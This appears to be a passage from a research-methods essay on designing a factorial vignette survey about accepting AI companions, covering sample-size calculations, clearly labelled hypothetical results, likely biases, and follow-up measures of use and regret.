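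Ellen's lottery addresses a common problem with vignettes, which is that people who read one new fact tend to infer others. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, told some Americans that a country was a democracy and others that it wasn't. Those who read about a democracy were more likely to think the country was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. Asking people to think about the country in the abstract didn't help. Stating extra facts helped with beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, but not with other beliefs.

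The most successful approach made the country's government depend on chance, in this case on whether an assassin's bullet hit the president in the head or the shoulder. In another of their tests, a lottery for childcare places solved the problem only partly, perhaps because respondents didn't know the odds. Ellen's vignette therefore specifies equal chances. Without the lottery, people who read that the company wants her to use the companion more might assume that the company also overcharges her or sells her secrets.

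### How many respondents the survey needs

Suppose that 44% of respondents accept when the company tunes the companion for use, and 56% accept when it serves Ellen's goals. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference of 12 points, the number of people who must read each wording is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.56 and *p*₂ = 0.44, the formula gives about 268 people per group. Each group covers four of the eight versions, so rounding up to 272 gives 68 people per version, or 544 in all. The same 544 people are enough to test challenge and predictability too, whereas three separate experiments would need 1,632.

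Splitting disagreement from difficult tasks would double the number of versions to 16, but each comparison would need no more people. Each version would have 34 readers instead of 68.

An interaction is a difference between differences, and measuring one precisely takes many more people. For example, people might welcome disagreement from a companion tuned to serve Ellen's goals but suspect manipulation when the company has tuned it to take up more of her time. To measure this, the researcher estimates the effect of disagreement separately for each kind of tuning and subtracts one estimate from the other. The result depends on four groups of 136 people rather than two groups of 272, so its standard error is twice as large. Halving that error would take four times as many people.

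| What the researcher wants to detect | People needed in all |
|---|---|
| A 12-point effect of one feature | About 540 |
| A 12-point interaction between two features | About 2,200 |
| A 6-point interaction between two features | About 8,700 |
| A 12-point interaction among all three features | About 8,700 |

The 6-point row is probably the realistic one, since an interaction is often smaller than the effects it modifies. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, treats half the size of those effects as a reasonable default. With 544 people, the survey would have about a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. A significant estimate would on average be more than three times the true size, because only an exaggerated estimate could pass the test. Low power is common in psychology. *How Many Participants Do I Need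 to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 recent studies and found a median power of 18% to detect a typical interaction.

Pashley and colleagues' formula defines an interaction as half the difference between differences, so the 12-point interaction in the table counts as 6 points. Entering 12 would give a sample of about 540, a quarter of the size needed.

Showing each person several versions can increase statistical power. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), an experiment on asking colleagues for help, each respondent rated ten of 36 vignettes. But someone who reads about Ellen twice, with only the sentence about tuning changed, can guess what the researcher is studying. As a compromise, researchers can show everyone a second version after they have answered the first, and report the first answers separately.

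Dividing the 5% significance threshold by three, to correct for testing three features, raises the required sample to about 730. A researcher who names tuning as the main question in advance can reasonably keep the sample at 544 and treat the other two results as exploratory.

### What the results would and wouldn't imply

Suppose that 256 of the 544 respondents (47%) accept, 207 refuse, 60 say it makes no difference and 21 don't know. The acceptances divide as follows.

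| Feature | Accepted | Accepted with the other wording | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Disagrees and sets tasks: 136 of 272 (50%) | Agrees: 120 of 272 (44%) | 6 points (−3 to 14) |
| Predictability | Unpredictable: 127 of 272 (47%) | Steady: 129 of 272 (47%) | −1 point (−9 to 8) |
| Tuning | Serves her goals: 152 of 272 (56%) | Increases use: 104 of 272 (38%) | 18 points (9 to 26) |

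Tuning matters to these respondents. Ellen is equally happy with every version, so a hedonist has no reason to distinguish between them. Either people think it matters whose purposes her companion serves, or they didn't believe she would be just as happy with a companion tuned for engagement. Asking respondents how happy they imagined her to be would help separate these explanations. The result would not show that people avoid products tuned for engagement, since nobody in the survey had to give one up.

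The interval for challenge includes both zero and the 12-point effect that the survey was designed to detect, so it would be a mistake to report that challenge made no difference. Predictability is closer to a real null result, because an effect of more than about 9 points in either direction is unlikely. Even so, some respondents may like surprises on Ellen's behalf while others dislike them, and these preferences could cancel out in the average.

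The answers other than "accept" need their own analysis. If the challenging companion moved 30 people from "refuse" to "it makes no difference", the acceptance rate would stay the same even though those people viewed the companion more favorably.

The overall 47% is the least informative result. It is an average over eight versions the researcher made up, and it would presumably rise if the companion offered three extra points of happiness instead of one.

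Here is how the interaction between challenge and tuning might look:

| | Serves her goals | Increases use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees and sets tasks | 82 of 136 (60%) | 54 of 136 (40%) | 21 points |
| Agrees | 70 of 136 (51%) | 50 of 136 (37%) | 15 points |

The data are too imprecise to show whether tuning matters more when the companion is challenging. The gap between the two differences is 6 points, with an interval from about −11 to 22.

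None of this shows whether people mind that Ellen's company is *artificial*. The researcher could test this by adding four versions in which a human pen friend, whom Ellen will never meet, replaces the program. The pen friend would help with her goals and vary in challenge and predictability as the program does. Another 272 respondents would be enough to compare the pen friend with the program that serves her goals. If 60% accepted the pen friend and 56% the program, most of the resistance to the program would seem to be about losing in-person company.

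### The likeliest failures

Three problems seem most likely. The table shows which way each would probably push the results, where that is clear.

| Failure | Effect on overall acceptance | Effect on the comparisons | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about the company | Lowers it | Exaggerates the effect of tuning | Ask what the companion costs and whether the company sells conversations |
| Disapproval of other people's use | Probably lowers it | Unclear | Have half the respondents read "you" instead of "Ellen" |
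| Current users defending their habits | Raises it | Shrinks all three effects | Report users and non-users separately |

The lottery should spread doubts about the company evenly across the versions, but it can't remove them. If people who read that the company wants more use still think it more likely to sell Ellen's conversations, part of the 18 points comes from worries about privacy. Whether that is a flaw depends on the survey's purpose. A regulator who wants to know how people judge actual products might want those doubts included, since the companies that design their products to increase use may well be the ones that sell data.

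Asking about Ellen keeps respondents' own friendships out of the answer but may lead them to judge her. Teenagers quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) worry that people will treat users of AI companions as morally lesser. A respondent who looks down on such users may refuse on Ellen's behalf without thinking much about what is good for her. It isn't certain that asking about someone else lowers acceptance, because Weijers's students were more willing to accept the machine for Boris than for themselves. *The New Social Image* (2026), a study of AI in team meetings, handled a similar problem by randomly assigning people to take their own point of view or a colleague's.

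Current users could make up a large part of the sample. In Kirk and colleagues' survey of British adults, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. If a third of respondents are users, and defensiveness makes them 15 points more likely to accept, overall acceptance rises by 5 points. The measured effects of a companion's features also shrink, because someone who would accept any companion ignores its features. If all users did this, an 18-point effect among everyone else would appear as 12 points in the whole sample. Users may also accept because they know more about companions than other people, so the researcher shouldn't simply remove them.

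### Comparing answers with later use

Vignettes have a mixed record of predicting behaviour. For *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers offering apprenticeships. Applicants with Turkish names were invited 7 percentage points less often. Eight weeks later, the researchers asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, and the difference disappeared among the 480 who completed it. It was still absent after the researchers excluded employers who rushed or tended to give socially desirable answers.

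A more encouraging result comes from *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015), which compared survey answers about immigrants with real votes on their citizenship. When respondents judged two immigrants side by side, the survey estimates came within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average. Neither study is much like choosing a companion, so the survey about Ellen needs its own follow-up.

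Respondents who use a companion, or plan to try one, would answer a second question about whether using it more over the next twelve weeks would be good for them. They would also predict their weekly hours and set a limit. With their permission, the researcher would then collect their actual hours from the app and ask them each week about regret.

*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) treats regret as a comparison, made after a session, between what someone got from it and what they could have got by using the time differently. It cites an analysis of over 34,000 phone screenshots in which regret was highest when people strayed from what they had picked up the phone to do. The researcher should therefore ask people before some of their sessions what they intend to do, and ask afterwards whether they would rather have spent the time differently.

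The coding rule in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, is also useful. It counts regret only when the user connects it with the AI's influence. "I wish I'd been kinder to my sister" wouldn't count, but "I wish I hadn't listened when the chatbot told me to skip her party" would.

Invented results for four people show why the researcher needs all of these measures:

| Would more use be good for you? | Weekly limit | Average use | Regret | Reading |
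|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7 hours | 6 hours | Rare | Use matches her answer |
| No | 3 hours | 9 hours | Most weeks | Use has outrun what she wants |
| No | 3 hours, later raised to 9 | 8 hours | Rare | She has changed her mind |
| Yes | 7 hours | 2 hours | Rare | She overestimated its appeal |

If we look only at hours, the second and third people's answers both failed to predict their behaviour. But the woman who regrets most weeks still agrees with her original answer, which is some evidence that it was a considered preference. The case of the woman who raised her limit is harder to interpret. She may have found the companion better than she expected, or it may have gradually changed what she wants. It would help to ask her again after two weeks without it, and to check when she raised the limit, because a change made on a Sunday morning is more convincing evidence of a considered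 preference than one made at midnight in the middle of a conversation.

People who stop using the companion should stay in the study. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes users who quit because they thought the chatbot was harming them, and if the researcher dropped such people, regret would look rarer than it is. The follow-up needs about 80 people remaining in each group to detect a difference between 20% and 40% regretting their use. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, 89% finished, so each group would have to start with at least 90, and more people will probably drop out over twelve weeks.

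### What existing scales measure

The follow-up could also measure how close people feel to their companions. In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) asked 467 adults who talk to AI socially to rate 44 statements beginning "My connection with [Name]", and kept the twelve that grouped together best. Seven concern what the user gains, such as "makes me better", and five concern the bond itself, such as "involves mutual care".

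The five items about the bond are more useful here than the items about gains. People who regarded their AI as a friend, partner or relative gave the bond items an average of 4.90 out of 7, while people who regarded it as an assistant or collaborator gave them 3.18. The averages for the gains items were much closer, at 5.62 and 4.96. People with practical motives for using AI also tended to score higher on gains, so someone who mainly wants help with spreadsheets could look fairly attached on those items.

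The scale can't replace the questions about limits and regret. Every item is positive, so a user who is glad of the relationship and one who wishes she could leave it could both score high. People without a companion can't take it, since they have no connection to rate. A second sample of 249 people supported the scale's division into two parts, though the measures of fit were mixed, and neither part was reliably linked to loneliness. Three-quarters of the first sample described a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, and all testing was in English.

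Researchers could also use HAABI, a newer scale developed in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026). *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looks for signs of overreliance in the conversations themselves, which would provide a check on what users report. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey about emotional support from chatbots, includes two questions worth copying: how often an AI has encouraged the user to keep talking, and whether an AI should do that. The answers can show that a user has noticed this encouragement and objects to it, even if she keeps spending more time with the AI.

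### Adapting the survey to a feed

Most of the design also works for a social media feed. Ellen might already spend half of her free evenings on one and be deciding whether to spend nearly all of them there. Real people write most of the posts, so respondents need to know from the vignette whether the feed would replace, for example, dinners with friends or television. They also need to know whether her friends will stay on the feed. Otherwise, some respondents will accept only so that she isn't left out.

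For the feed, challenge would mean posts that argue against Ellen's views or teach her something difficult. Unpredictability would mean a shuffled order instead of the best posts first. The sentence about tuning could stay almost the same, which would allow a comparison between the two products. If serving Ellen's goals raised acceptance by 18 points for the companion and by 5 for the feed, it would seem to matter more whose purposes a product serves when that product is a companion. But that 13-point gap is an interaction too, and detecting it would take about 1,900 people across the two surveys.
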